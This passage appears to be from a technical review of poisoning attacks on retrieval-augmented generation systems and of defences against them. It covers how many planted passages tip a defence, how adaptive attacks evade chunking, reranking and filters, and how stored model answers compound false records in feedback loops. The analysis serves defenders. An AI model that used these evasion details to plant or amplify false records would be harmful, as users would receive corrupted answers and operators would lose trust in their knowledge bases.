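The vote among the models is a more likely cause of the extra six points of attack success on Natural Questions than the third layer's second search, which Mohanty and colleagues blame. On several questions, Claude gave the correct answer or pointed out that the evidence was contradictory, but the two smaller models outvoted it. Mohanty and colleagues argue that when the models disagree, the system discards the least trusted passage, which by then is the genuine one. Their own counts don't fit this explanation well. The third layer discarded genuine passages mostly when there was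 no attack, because the models had phrased the same fact differently, and never when three or more passages were planted.

### How many planted passages are too many

Mohanty and colleagues expected the second layer to work as long as planted passages made up less than half of the top-k. They then measured the share at which planted passages start to get higher consistency scores than genuine ones, which was 0.214 on Natural Questions, 0.251 on HotpotQA and 0.558 on MS-MARCO.

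The prediction of 0.5 was based on the number of passages, but the consistency score is based on word counts. Passages written to support the same false claim share many words, so on the first two datasets they dominate the score while they are still a minority. MS-MARCO is different because its genuine passages are short web snippets that also share much standard wording.

With five passages, the planted share can rise only in steps of 0.2. Two planted passages are therefore enough to tip the ranking on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, but on MS-MARCO it takes three, as the majority rule predicts. The help desk has one planted passage in five, a share of 0.2. If its documents behave like Natural Questions, that share is just below the tipping point, and one more planted passage would take it well above.

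A system below the tipping point is still vulnerable, since attacks succeeded on 13% of questions at a share of 0.2. At 0.4 they succeeded on 42%. Mohanty and colleagues did not test the undefended system at each share, so it is unclear how much the two layers reduced these rates.

They also tried to predict the tipping point $\rho^*$ from the average word overlap among genuine passages, $\sigma_c$, and among planted ones, $\sigma_p$:

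$$\rho^* \approx \frac{\sigma_c}{\sigma_p + \sigma_c}$$

This gave 0.459, 0.417 and 0.508, which is far too high for the first two datasets, so they rejected the formula. For now, a defender has to measure the tipping point on their own collection.

Mohanty and colleagues also made the test easier for the defence by labelling the planted passages as coming from a bad source, which lowered their trust scores by 0.18 compared with passages from an unknown source. A real attacker's documents would not come with that label. Even so, when four of the five passages were planted, the most trusted passage was a planted one on 32% of Natural Questions items and 63% of HotpotQA items.

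Large collections use approximate search, which is faster than exact search but sometimes misses passages that exact search would find. At the fastest setting tested, it found only 72% of the passages it should have. Mohanty and colleagues calculate that if the missing passages are all genuine, a single planted passage has a share of about 0.26, which is above the tipping point for Natural Questions. Their calculation leaves the missing places empty, but a real system would fill them with less relevant passages. The share would then stay at 0.2, though the system would still have less evidence against the false passage.

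### Chunking and reranking

More realistic tests have so far favoured the attacker, but they can also favour the defender. Many published tests insert each planted text whole and use the retriever's first ranking, while company systems often cut documents into chunks and rerank the results.

Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, tested how chunking and reranking affect known attacks. Across six models and three datasets, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded on 84–93% of questions when the system only retrieved and answered, and on 12–17% when it also used chunking and reranking. Accuracy without an attack hardly changed. Chunking can separate the part of a planted document that matches the question from the part that gives the false answer, and rerankers rank a chunk higher if it answers the question by itself.

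The size of the drop probably depends on chunk length, which was at most 512 characters, or about 80 words. With 128-character chunks, the best chunk of a typical PoisonedRAG document kept 32% of the whole document's search score. With 512-character chunks, it kept about 70%, which is roughly what Nie and colleagues found a chunk needs to survive reranking. A system with longer chunks may therefore get less protection.

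The original rates may also be too high. For GPT-4o on Natural Questions without the two extra steps, Nie and colleagues report 88% attack success and 33% accuracy. These add up to 121%, so at least 21% of the answers must have counted as both correct and successfully attacked.

Chunking and reranking did not stop an adaptive attacker. Nie and colleagues designed a new attack for the full system, using openly available models similar to those in the system, and it succeeded on 89–96% of questions. The attack still succeeded on 65–86% when they added InstructRAG, Astute RAG, TrustRAG or SeCon-RAG.

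### Collections with more correct evidence

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 attacks and 7 defences under the same conditions, with GPT-4o-mini, five retrieved passages and five runs per test. The tests used five standard datasets and two expanded versions of each, one with 5 and one with 30 extra passages per question that supported the correct answer. The table shows how often PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG-AK succeeded without a defence. CorruptRAG-AK aims to make each planted passage effective by itself.

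| Attack and dataset | Original collection | 5 extra correct passages | 30 extra correct passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, Natural Questions | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| PoisonedRAG, HotpotQA | 81% | 20% | 5% |
| PoisonedRAG, MS-MARCO | 81% | 30% | 8% |
| CorruptRAG-AK, Natural Questions | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| CorruptRAG-AK, HotpotQA | 99% | 47% | 12% |
| CorruptRAG-AK, MS-MARCO | 96% | 66% | 44% |

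For most questions in the original Natural Questions collection, the retriever returned only one passage that supported the correct answer. The extra passages pushed some planted ones out of the top five results and outnumbered the rest.

A real collection would probably benefit less. Zhang and colleagues put the target question at the start of every extra passage, so they ranked higher than ordinary pages on the same subject would. Redundancy also makes the help desk's pages harder to keep correct. If 30 pages give the warranty length, the maker has to correct all 30 when the warranty changes, and any pages it misses become false evidence.

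On the original Natural Questions collection, only TrustRAG came close to stopping PoisonedRAG, cutting attack success from 62% to 5%. RobustRAG cut it to 31%, and Astute RAG and InstructRAG only to 57–58%. But TrustRAG often removed every retrieved passage, even when all of them were genuine. On the version of HotpotQA with 30 extra passages per question, it removed 98% of the genuine text retrieved, although that text had already limited the attack to 5% of questions without the defence.

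### Conversations and agents

Zhang and colleagues also tested multi-turn conversations, in which a model rewrites the customer's latest question using the earlier ones before it searches. With GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 44%, because its passages were written for the original question and matched the rewritten one less well. But a model had scripted the earlier turns around the correct answer, so the test doesn't show what happens when those turns contain the system's own mistakes. The next section describes how such mistakes can build up.

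For agents that look up earlier tasks and solutions in a memory, the results depended on both the model and the attack. The AgentPoison attack succeeded 83% of the time with GPT-4o and 4% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while an adapted version of PoisonedRAG succeeded 25% of the time with GPT-4o and 47% with Claude. A developer who had tested only one of these attacks would have picked the model more vulnerable to the other. In this test, too, the false memories came from an attacker and not from the agent's own errors.

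### What a filter costs before the model answers

*Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures how much useful evidence a filter removes. The study covers only retrieval, using 623 queries from two small collections, SciFact and NFCorpus, which covers nutrition and medicine. Its measure, nDCG, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top of the results. With no attack and no filter, nDCG was 0.465 for SciFact and 0.267 for NFCorpus.

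The filter removed documents whose wording overlapped too much with the question. At its loosest setting, it caught every planted document in a crude attack. The table shows the results against a less obvious attack.

| Filter setting | Queries with a planted document in the top ten (SciFact / NFCorpus) | nDCG with no attack (SciFact / NFCorpus) |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5.3% / 0.3% | 0.082 / 0.065 |
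| Loose | 78.0% / 22.3% | 0.440 / 0.134 |

The strict setting blocked nearly all the planted documents but ruined the search results. The loose setting barely lowered the score for SciFact, but it halved the score for NFCorpus and let many planted documents through. No setting worked well for both collections. At the help desk, such a filter might remove a genuine support page titled "How long is the warranty?" because it matches the customer's question so closely.

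Sung and colleagues also reranked the results for variety, but the share of queries with a planted document in the top ten stayed at 100% for SciFact and 91% for NFCorpus.

### Reading a reported attack success rate

Before relying on a reported rate, a reader can check the following:

- **What counts as a success.** An output can mention the false answer without endorsing it, and the choice of measure can change the verdict on a defence. In the HotpotQA test by Dahal and Xiong, with one planted passage per question, TrustRAG made no difference to the number of mentions but cut endorsements from 35 in 100 to 11.
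- **Whether the defence causes new failures.** In the same test, TrustRAG removed the false answer from 20 responses and added it to 20 others. When Dahal and Xiong read these 40 cases, they confirmed 16 of the removals but only 6 of the additions, since most of the others mentioned the false answer in order to question it. A prompt that told the model to be careful with unreliable evidence raised the number of endorsements from 35 to 61.
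- **Whether the attack works without the defence.** Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in which the attack recovered almost nothing from the unprotected system. A low rate for the protected system then shows only that the attack was weak. The undefended figure must also come from the same attacker, as the TriShieldRAG results show.
- **How many of the top-k passages the attacker planted.** One detector that Dahal and Xiong tested caught 59 of 60 successful attacks with one planted passage among five, and none with five. The share of the whole collection says little about the risk. In the tests by Sung and colleagues, five planted documents made up only 0.1% of SciFact but could take half of the top ten.
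- **What the defence does without an attack.** The report should give accuracy and the share of genuine passages removed. TrustRAG raised the number of HotpotQA answers containing the attacker's answer by 12 in 100 even when nothing was planted.
- **How many questions and runs there were.** In a pilot by Mohanty and colleagues with ten questions, results on identical inputs varied by 15 points. With 100 questions, they varied by at most 2.3.
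- **Which collection the test used.** *Semantic Chameleon* treats the subject of the collection as the main security variable, and notes that the perplexity-based RAGuard of Cheng and colleagues had limited effect on technical documents. A good result on Wikipedia may not apply to appliance manuals.
- **Whether the attacker knew the defence, and which layer stopped the attack.** If one layer did nearly all the work, the rate shows how hard that layer is to evade, however many others there are.

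## Why a filter on each retrieval does not keep the stored context correct

In nearly all the tests so far, the collection stayed the same between questions. If a system stores its answers, the collection changes as the system runs. A retrieval-time filter can make each error less likely, but it cannot affect errors the system has already stored.

### The stored context as a state

Let $C_t$ be the validated context before question $t$. It contains all the text that the system treats as checked evidence, including the answers it has accepted so far. For each question $q_t$, the system does the following:

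1. It retrieves the top-k passages, $R(q_t, C_t)$.
2. The retrieval-time filter removes some of them, which leaves the evidence $E_t$.
3. The model writes an answer $y_t$ from $E_t$.
4. The acceptance gate, the check that decides whether the system may store an answer, passes it ($G_t = 1$) or rejects it ($G_t = 0$).

The stored context then changes as follows:

$$C_{t+1} = \begin{cases} C_t \cup \{y_t\} & \text{if } G_t = 1 \\ C_t & \text{if } G_t = 0 \end{cases}$$

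The filter acts only in step 2. It removes a suspicious passage from $E_t$ but leaves it in $C_t$, so a planted page that was filtered out for one question can still be retrieved for a later one. The filter sets no limit on the false share of $C_{t+1}$, the fraction of its records that are wrong, and affects it only indirectly, by making a wrong answer less likely in step 3.

Suppose $C_t$ holds $n$ records with a false share of $f$, and the next accepted answer is wrong with probability $w$. The expected change in the false share is

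$$\frac{nf + w}{n+1} - f = \frac{w - f}{n+1}$$

*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same equation for an agent that stores every answer. The false share moves towards $w$, rising if new records are worse on average than the old ones and falling if they are better. If a filter and a gate together held $w$ at 1% indefinitely, the false share would approach 1%. But the model writes each answer from $C_t$, so $w$ depends on what the store already contains. Published tests measure a filter's error rate on a collection with a known number of planted passages. That rate is not an upper limit on $w$ for a store that also contains the system's own mistakes.

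*StateRAG* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies an accept-or-keep rule of this kind to the notes a system builds up while answering a single question. If a proposed note fails a check, the system keeps the old notes and tries again. In a test on 600 questions that each need several passages, the system rejected a note on 120. On those 120, it scored 61.0 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, compared with 40.5 for a version without the checks. But the checks test whether sources match, for example whether a passage came from the search it lists, so a planted page with an accurate source record would pass.

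### The warranty example, continued

Suppose the help desk starts adding its accepted answers to the stored context. It answers from each passage separately and takes a vote, which tolerates two corrupted passages if all five genuine ones would have agreed. It then uses a grounding check, which accepts an answer if the cited passage supports it.

Before anyone asks how long the warranty lasts, two customers ask related questions. One writes, "My machine failed in its fourth year. Do I have to pay for the repair?" The other writes, "Should I buy extra cover for year three?" Each question retrieves the planted page and four pages on other matters, such as booking a repair or registering a purchase. None of those four pages contains an answer, so "five years" is chosen 1–0 in both votes. Both answers cite a page in the collection that does state five years, so they pass the grounding check and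 the help desk stores them.

A third customer then asks the original question. Suppose the stored answers state the warranty length so plainly that they rank in the top five and push out two genuine pages. The table shows the resulting votes.

| Question | Records that give a length | Votes for two years – five years |
|---|---|---|
| Repair in the fourth year | The planted page | 0–1 |
| Extra cover for year three | The planted page | 0–1 |
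| Length of the warranty | Two genuine pages, the planted page and two stored answers | 2–3 |
| Length of the warranty, after the maker deletes the planted page | Two genuine pages and three stored answers | 2–3 |

Without write-back, the third vote would have gone 4–1 to the correct answer. The attacker planted one page and has done nothing since. The proof behind the vote is still valid, but it covers at most two corrupted passages, and there are now three.

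By the last row, the help desk has also stored its wrong answer to the original question. After the maker deletes the planted page, three false records remain, and they are still enough to produce the wrong answer. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same change in agents that update their own memory and tools. An attack that would have ended with the session persists once the agent writes its result to memory. The paper's analysis excludes plain append-only memories, but a false record outlasts the attack in those too.

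Requiring three matching votes would have prevented the first two errors, and an influence filter might have too. But both would also block answers that only one genuine page supports.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose the help desk gives a wrong answer and stores it on 1% of questions. If the errors are independent, the probability that 100 questions leave at least one false record is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

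After 500 questions it is over 99%.

A rate of 1% is realistic for a defended system under attack. The Tri-Layer Sieve, for example, left an attack success rate of 3% on Natural Questions. If an acceptance gate then passed 41% of the wrong answers, the rate one study measured for GPT-5.4, about 1.2% of targeted questions would produce a false record.

Real errors are not independent, because a single planted page can cause errors on every question about the warranty and none on questions about delivery. This clustering makes it more likely that 100 questions produce no false records, but the expected number of false records is still one. When errors occur, several tend to concern the same subject, which is the worst case for a system that compares records on that subject.

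The calculation gives the number of false records but does not show that their share grows. If the rate stayed at 1%, about 10 of 1,000 stored answers would be false. If those ten were spread over ten subjects, they might do little harm, because each would compete with several correct records. But if all ten were about the warranty, they could fill the top five results for a question about it. The share of false records can therefore be low across the whole store and very high among those retrieved for a particular question.

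The calculation also uses a fixed error rate. But at the help desk, the first two stored errors caused the third, so the rate rose as errors accumulated in the store.

### A model with feedback

*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) models this feedback in agents that save each task they attempt, grade their own work and read the saved records when a similar task comes up. The study involved no attacker and no planted text, so all the false records were the agents' own mistakes. Trusted records, meaning those the agent graded correct, correspond to accepted answers here.

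The model has four quantities. The table gives the values for a worked example, which combines measurements from different tasks with one made-up figure.

| Quantity | Meaning | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base error, $e_0$ | Error rate when no trusted record is false | 0.20 | Illustrative |
| Coupling, $\kappa$ | How steeply the error rate rises with the false share | 0.38 | Measured on a database task |
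| Leniency, $\ell$ | Probability that the gate passes a wrong answer | 0.41 | Measured for GPT-5.4 on factual questions |
| Sensitivity, $s$ | Probability that the gate passes a correct answer | 0.90 | Measured on the database task |

If a fraction $p$ of the trusted records are false, the system's error rate is

$$e(p) = e_0 + \kappa p$$

with a maximum of 1. Of all new answers, a fraction $e\ell$ are wrong and pass the gate, and a fraction $(1-e)s$ are correct and pass. The false share among newly accepted answers is therefore

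$$q(p) = \frac{e(p)\,\ell}{e(p)\,\ell + (1 - e(p))\,s}$$

This is the quantity $w$ from the first equation, now written as a function of the store's contents. The store stops changing on average when new records are exactly as bad as old ones, which means $p = q(p)$. Multiplying out and collecting terms gives a quadratic equation:

$$\kappa(\ell - s)\,p^2 + \big(e_0(\ell - s) + s - \kappa\ell\big)\,p - e_0\ell = 0$$

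With the values in the table, it becomes

$$-0.1862\,p^2 + 0.6462\,p - 0.082 = 0$$

One solution is $p \approx 0.132$. The other is above 1, so it cannot be a share. The false share settles near 13.2%.

Without feedback, $\kappa$ is zero and the error rate stays at 20%. The false share is then $0.082/(0.082 + 0.72)$, or 10.2%. With feedback, the false share of new records rises in stages. It starts at 10.2%, when the store has no false records. Once 10.2% of the whole store is false, the error rate is 23.9% and 12.5% of new records are false. In the next stages the share rises to 13.0% and then 13.2%, where it levels off with an error rate of about 25%.

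In this model, the false share can settle at zero only if the system never errs on a clean store or the gate never passes a wrong answer. If the gate passes everything, the false share settles at $e_0/(1-\kappa)$, which is 32%. A better filter that halves the base error to 10% lowers the settled false share from 13.2% to 6.0%, provided it works as well on a store that contains its past failures as on a clean one.

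#### What Asadolahi and colleagues measured

In a test of leniency, models answered factual questions and graded their own answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 31% of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. The method for establishing the correct answers differed somewhat between models, so these figures can't be used to rank them.

The share of accepted answers that are false depends on how hard the questions are as well as how lenient the gate is, because harder questions give the gate more wrong answers to pass. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 144 of its own 300 answers in one set as correct, but only 15 of those were. At least 45% of the wrong answers in that set got through. The same study gives 31% for this model, so the two figures presumably come from different questions. Other gates also let errors through. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) accepts a fact only if the model reproduces it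 consistently, and it reduced contamination by only 20–62% on records of real conversations, depending on the model.

To measure coupling, Asadolahi and colleagues used BIRD, a set of 1,534 questions that an agent must turn into database queries. The agent read four of its earlier attempts for each question. It was wrong 32% of the time when none of the four was a trusted error and 61% of the time when all four were. A straight line fitted to all the data had a slope of 0.38. The slope was also positive within each of three difficulty levels, from 0.32 to 0.40, which suggests that the link is not only due to harder questions both retrieving worse records and producing more errors. The slope rose from 0.15 when the agent read one earlier attempt to 0.44 when it read eight.

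*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found a similar effect in a driving task, where agents that read their own stored attempts did worse than agents that read correct ones.

On BIRD, leniency was 76% and the base error 32%, both much higher than in the worked example. With these values, the model predicts a false share of 45% with feedback and 28% without it. The actual share was 42%. This is limited evidence for feedback because the same run supplied both the inputs and the outcome. A fitted line passes through the averages of its data, so the model was likely to reproduce the run's average error rate, which largely determines the false share. A stronger test would estimate the four values on one set of tasks and predict the false share on another.

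The 13.2% therefore illustrates how the parts interact and is not a forecast for any RAG system. The model also treats the store as one well-mixed pool, but Chen and colleagues followed single facts and found that most runs ended with nearly all records true or nearly all false, as the next section describes. An average of 13.2% could then mean that the records are correct for most subjects and almost entirely wrong for a few.

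### What reuse does to each defence's signal

Reuse also changes what the defences measure. *DenialRAG* (2026) tests paraphrasing, InstructRAG, TrustRAG, RobustRAG and Astute RAG against attacks that need only one planted document. All five operate after the collection has been poisoned, according to the paper. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have run any of these five, or any of the other filters and sanitisers in the earlier sections, in a write-back loop. The effects below are inferred from how each defence works, apart from one experiment on majority voting.

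Stored answers are fluent because a language model wrote them, so a perplexity filter is unlikely to flag a false one. They may also shift the filter's thresholds. RAGuard, by Cheng and colleagues, sets its thresholds from a random sample of the collection. If the help desk recalculates the thresholds after storing thousands of answers, the sample will contain many of its own answers, and ordinary pages from the manual may start to score as unusual.

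Filters that check similarity to the question would have the opposite problem. A stored answer often repeats the customer's wording, so it matches the next similar question better than any manual page does. The Tri-Layer Sieve's wording layer might therefore remove true and false stored answers alike. That would protect the next answer but defeat the purpose of storing answers.

Clustering filters treat close resemblance between texts as a sign that they were planted, but one model's answers to similar questions also resemble one another, whether they are right or wrong. TrustRAG might therefore delete a tight group of correct stored answers. The Sieve keeps the largest group, so it would keep a group of false stored answers if that group became the largest.

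Two matching planted passages can defeat the leave-one-out check by Kumar and colleagues. With write-back, an attacker needs to plant only one, because the system writes the others. In the third warranty question, leaving out any one of the three false records still leaves two false records alongside the two genuine pages, so the answer may not change and the check may not identify any of the false records.

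Several false records can also get past a filter that relies on attention scores. The Attention-Variance Filter removes a passage only if the variance of the scores exceeds 26.2. If one of ten passages received half of the model's attention and the rest shared the other half equally, the variance would be 178 and the filter would remove that passage. If three false records split the first half equally instead, the variance would be only 19, and the filter would stop without removing anything.

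Voting is the one family with direct evidence. Suppose each of five retrieved records is false with probability $p$, independently of the others, and every record gives an answer. The chance that at least three are false is

$$10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

The chance of a false majority is about 2% when $p$ is 13%, 32% when it is 40%, and 68% when it is 60%. A majority vote therefore makes the share of false answers smaller than the share of false records in the store when those records are a minority, and larger when they are a majority. Chen and colleagues found the same reversal with an acceptance gate that let in only answers matching the majority. Across five models, the gate helped or made no difference when the store started mostly true. When the store started mostly false, it ended about 99% false with every model. This gate controlled what entered the store, whereas RobustRAG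 votes on each answer, so the experiment is related but does not test RobustRAG.

Sanitisers that look for support have a similar weakness. Cordon-MAS, by Yu and colleagues, lowers a claim's risk score in proportion to its support. With two stored answers among the five records, the false claim of "five years" has support from two of the other four claims. Its risk is then at most 0.5, below the 0.65 at which the Auditor rejects a claim. Each genuine claim has only one supporter left among the other four, so its risk can reach 0.75, and the formula can rate true claims as more dangerous than false ones.

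Checks against the model's own knowledge degrade least, because storing an answer does not change what the model learned in training. For a fact that the model never learned, such as the warranty length, these checks never gave any protection. They can also fail if the system stores an answer that came from the model's memory. In the *O.C.* example from Wei and colleagues, text from memory ended up with the label "external information". If a system stored that answer, it could later retrieve it as an outside source, and the answer would agree with the model's memory because it was copied from there.

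The underlying problem in many of these cases is that several records share one origin. If the help desk had recorded that both stored answers came from the planted page, it could have counted all three false records as one vote, and the two genuine pages would have won 2–1. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends keeping provenance at every stage, including when a system summarises text and writes answers, but many of the sanitisers described earlier do not keep it.

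A robustness certificate holds only if the number of corrupted passages stays within a limit. Controlling who can edit documents is also no longer enough to justify assuming that limit, because the system's own mistakes count towards it. The survey *SoK* (2026) lists formal guarantees for agents that can both read and write their memory as an open problem.

A defence can also create the first false record. In the test by Dahal and Xiong, TrustRAG made the attacker's answer appear in more outputs even when nobody had planted anything. Without reuse, such an error affects one answer, but if it passes the gate and is stored, later answers can use it as evidence.

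### When reuse does little or no harm

The argument does not apply to a system that never reads its own answers. As a precaution, Niu and colleagues kept final answers out of the memory that their system carries from one question to the next. The system still reused other material, such as processed documents, summaries and search records. On a fixed sequence of questions, this reuse raised average F1 from 47.8 to 48.4 and cut token use by 4%. A system can therefore benefit somewhat from memory without storing its answers, although a model also wrote the summaries and could have made mistakes in them. An answer cache that only returns old answers word for word also carries less risk. It can repeat a wrong answer many times, but the model doesn't use that answer to write new ones.

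Correct answers accumulate as well as wrong ones. If the first customers had asked the original question, the vote would have gone 4–1 and the help desk would have stored "two years". Those records might then have outvoted the planted page on the oddly worded questions. Reuse can improve average performance even when the store contains many errors. In the database experiment by Asadolahi and colleagues, the agent with self-graded memory answered 54.0% of questions correctly, compared with 52.4% for the same agent without memory, even though 42% of its trusted records were wrong. This may be because even a faulty query shows the agent which tables to use.

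The average doesn't show whether the stored answers about a particular subject are correct, though. A thousand correct answers about delivery don't help a customer who asks about the warranty. Correct answers can also become false. If the maker extends the warranty from two years to three and updates every page, every stored answer of "two years" becomes false that day. A popular question may have produced dozens of these, enough that the model could easily follow them instead of the new pages.

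The most direct remedy is to go back to the original documents for every question. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) tested a related idea with agents that play text games and shop online. Many such agents write down general lessons from past tasks and reuse them. Their design, Anti-Persistence, instead keeps the records of what happened, works out guidance from them when needed and then discards that guidance. It had a higher success rate than an agent that stored only its lessons in all nine combinations of three benchmarks and three models. With Qwen3-Coder-Next on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, its success rate was 52.6%, compared with 34.0% for the agent that stored only lessons.

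Errors can still feed back in that design, because the records describe what the agent did, and bad guidance may have shaped its actions. Deleting a faulty lesson also does not correct the records or later lessons that came from it. A help desk is better placed because it has original documents that its answers did not influence. If it retrieves only from those documents, its stored answers cannot count as votes.

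An error can still return through a long conversation. Suppose the help desk tells a customer that the warranty lasts five years, and the customer asks, "Does the five-year warranty cover the motor?" The search covers only original documents, but it is likely to return the planted page because the question contains the false figure. To prevent this too, the system would have to check the customer's premise against the documents before answering.

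Going back to the documents requires a new search and a new answer each time, which an answer cache would avoid. It also leaves the planted page in place. Customers who ask about a fourth-year repair or extra cover would still get the wrong answer, though a customer who asks how long the warranty lasts would get the right answer by four votes to one.

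## What happened in experiments where systems reread their own answers

In some experiments where systems reread their own answers, researchers plant false records so that their effects are easy to trace. In others, researchers let the system make its own mistakes, as a help desk system would if nobody attacked it.

### A search collection that fills with model-written text

In *Spiral of Silence*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) ran an early version of the loop for ten rounds, with no planted errors in the main experiment. They used 200 questions each from the Natural Questions, WebQuestions, TriviaQA and PopQA datasets. In the first round, five models (GPT-3.5-Turbo, LLaMA2-13B, Qwen-14B, Baichuan2-13B and ChatGLM3-6B) each wrote a short document from memory for each question, and the system added these to a collection of human-written text. In later rounds, each model answered from the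 five documents that the retriever ranked highest, and the system, which had no acceptance gate, added those answers too.

At first the new text improved the search results. With BM25, a keyword search method, the share of TriviaQA questions with the correct answer in the top five results rose from 62.5% to 82%. Over the next nine rounds, the same measure fell for most retrievers, by an average of 21.4% on Natural Questions and 19.4% on PopQA, but the share of questions the models answered correctly barely changed.

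The search score fell but accuracy did not because the questions split into two groups. By the tenth round, the documents retrieved for a question the models got right almost always contained the correct answer, and those retrieved for a question they got wrong almost never did. When a question in the second group lost its last correct document, only the search score fell, because the models were already answering that question wrongly. By then, fewer than 1% of questions changed between right and wrong from one round to the next.

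Human-written text fell below 10% of the top 50 results, partly because the collection then held about 50 model-written documents per question. But most retrievers also tended to rank model-written text higher from the start. When there were only five model-written documents per question, these documents made up 81% of the top five results on Natural Questions with the embedding retriever BGE-base, but only 34% with BM25.

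In a separate test, the team replaced the first round's documents with ones written to support a chosen false answer. On Natural Questions and PopQA, the system then gave the false answer more often than the correct one. Accuracy recovered slightly in later rounds, but the false answers persisted through all ten.

The team also tested two retrieval-time filters in the loop without planted errors. One used a detector of AI-written text to keep only documents that seemed human-written. After ten rounds, human-written text still made up over 30% of the top five results for Natural Questions, but the filter lowered accuracy on every dataset, by more than 14% on TriviaQA. The other filter replaced documents that repeated one another. It maintained or improved accuracy but preserved little of the human text. Both filters worked on each retrieved set while the collection behind it kept changing,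 and they slowed the split between the two groups of questions without stopping it. Neither checks for false statements, so the results do not show how well a poisoning filter would work.

### One fact, asked 150 times

*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (September 2026), by a different Chen and colleagues, follows a single fact in much more detail. The experiment starts with ten records about a made-up company, each giving a figure for it. In the main runs, nine give a planted false figure that differs from the true one by a single digit. At each step, a model reads eight records drawn at random, answers an ordinary question about the figure, and adds its answer to the store. After 150 steps the store holds 160 records, 150 of them written by the model.

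The store is append-only, so the one true record stays in it and the false share cannot exceed 159/160, or 99.4%.

Chen and colleagues summarise each model's behaviour in a copy function, $\gamma(\varphi)$, which is the probability that the model answers falsely when a fraction $\varphi$ of the records it reads are false. A model that copied in exact proportion, with $\gamma(\varphi) = \varphi$, would on average leave the share of false records in the store unchanged, while one that answers falsely less often than this tends to reduce it.

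The copy function also gives a threshold for a store that is mostly true. If a small fraction $f$ of the records are false, a random draw of $k$ records contains a false one with probability of about $kf$. The model then copies it with probability $\gamma(1/k)$, so the next record is false with probability of about $kf\,\gamma(1/k)$. The false share grows if this is larger than $f$, which means

$$\gamma(1/k) > \frac{1}{k}$$

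With eight records, the threshold is 12.5%. Chen and colleagues tested it on 36 real facts about capital cities from Wikidata, in stores that were 10% false at the start. The threshold correctly predicted whether the false share would rise or fall in 353 of 360 runs, and in 39 of 40 runs with made-up facts. These counts would be less impressive if nearly all the runs moved in the same direction, because always predicting that direction would also score well.

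#### Two endings and little in between

Chen and colleagues ran each of five models 44 times, starting each run with nine in ten records false. Most runs ended with almost all records false, while about a fifth recovered without intervention and ended with mostly true records. Only 3.6% of the 220 runs ended with between about 31% and 51% of records false, compared with the 20.6% expected if outcomes had been spread evenly. The average final share of false records was 79%, but only 8% of runs ended within ten percentage points of it.

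| Model | Runs that ended mostly false |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 68% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 70% |
| Phi-4 | 73% |
| Ministral 8B | 82% |
| Qwen3 8B | 100% |

The first few answers often decided the outcome. In two of the Gemma runs, the model began by reading seven false records and one true one. In one run it gave the true figure and the store ended 6.9% false, while in the other it gave the false figure and the store ended 99.4% false. Chen and colleagues have no explanation for why the outcome settles so early.

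The problem persisted with a stronger model and with fewer false records at the start. All 20 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended with mostly false records. In a test of one model, half of the runs that began with one false record in ten also ended with mostly false records.

These results come from tests with made-up facts, so they overstate the danger for facts a model knows. When all eight records were false, the models copied the made-up figures every time. With capital cities, they copied the false answer 71% of the time for the capitals they knew least well and 41% of the time for those they knew best. A company's warranty is closer to the made-up figures, since the model may never have learned it.

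A developer could measure the copy function for their own system, but would need many topics. When Chen and colleagues measured it on three topics and simulated the loop, they predicted that 8.5% of Gemma's runs would end mostly false. When they measured it on the 44 topics used in the actual runs, they predicted 61%, close to the observed 68%.

### Four attempts to change the outcome

The first intervention was grounding. At 15 of the 150 steps, the system added a true record, as if someone had checked the original source. The timing mattered even though the number of checks was the same:

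| When the system added the 15 true records | Runs that ended mostly false |
|---|---|
| At the start | 20% |
| Spread evenly | 33% |
| At the end | 40% |
| Never | 47% |

Each row comes from only 15 runs, so the percentages are rough. The last figure rose to 79% in the larger set of 220, but the order held when Chen and colleagues repeated the three schedules with 220 runs each. True records help more when they are added early because they dilute a smaller store. Adding 15 to a store of 10 cuts the false share to 10/25, or 40%, of its previous value, while adding 15 to a store of 145 cuts it only to 145/160, or 91%. With 45 true records, 7% of runs ended mostly false if the records came early, but 47% did if they came late, the same as with no checks. A help desk with limited staff time would do better to check the first few answers on each subject than to audit the same number a year later.

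The second intervention was the majority gate from the previous section, which raised the false share to 0.993 in stores that began mostly false. Without the gate, some runs recovered because the model occasionally gave the true figure and the store kept it. The gate rejected such corrections because they disagreed with the false majority.

The third was a mark on each record showing its source. Marking records did not by itself make the models copy fewer false ones or reduce the number of runs that ended mostly false. Marks helped only when they correlated with whether a record was true. The mark "written by the model" is not very informative in this store, because the model's own answers are about as reliable as the records it read. At a help desk, "copied from the approved warranty terms" would be more informative. The test covered only labels that the model reads, not software that uses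 provenance to count several records from one origin as a single vote.

Finally, Chen and colleagues gave the model its own previous answer as a standing note, in place of some of the retrieved text. This helped in stores that started with mostly true content, although the result was weak in one of the three sets of runs. It had no consistent effect when the content started mostly false.

### Random retrieval and ranked retrieval

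A real RAG system ranks its records, whereas these runs drew them at random. To see how much that mattered, Chen and colleagues swapped in MiniLM, a small embedding model. The results cover two models with ten runs each:

| Store at the start | Random retrieval | Embedding ranking |
|---|---|---|
| One false record in ten | 53% ended mostly false | 3% |
| Nine false records in ten | 93% ended mostly false | 100% |

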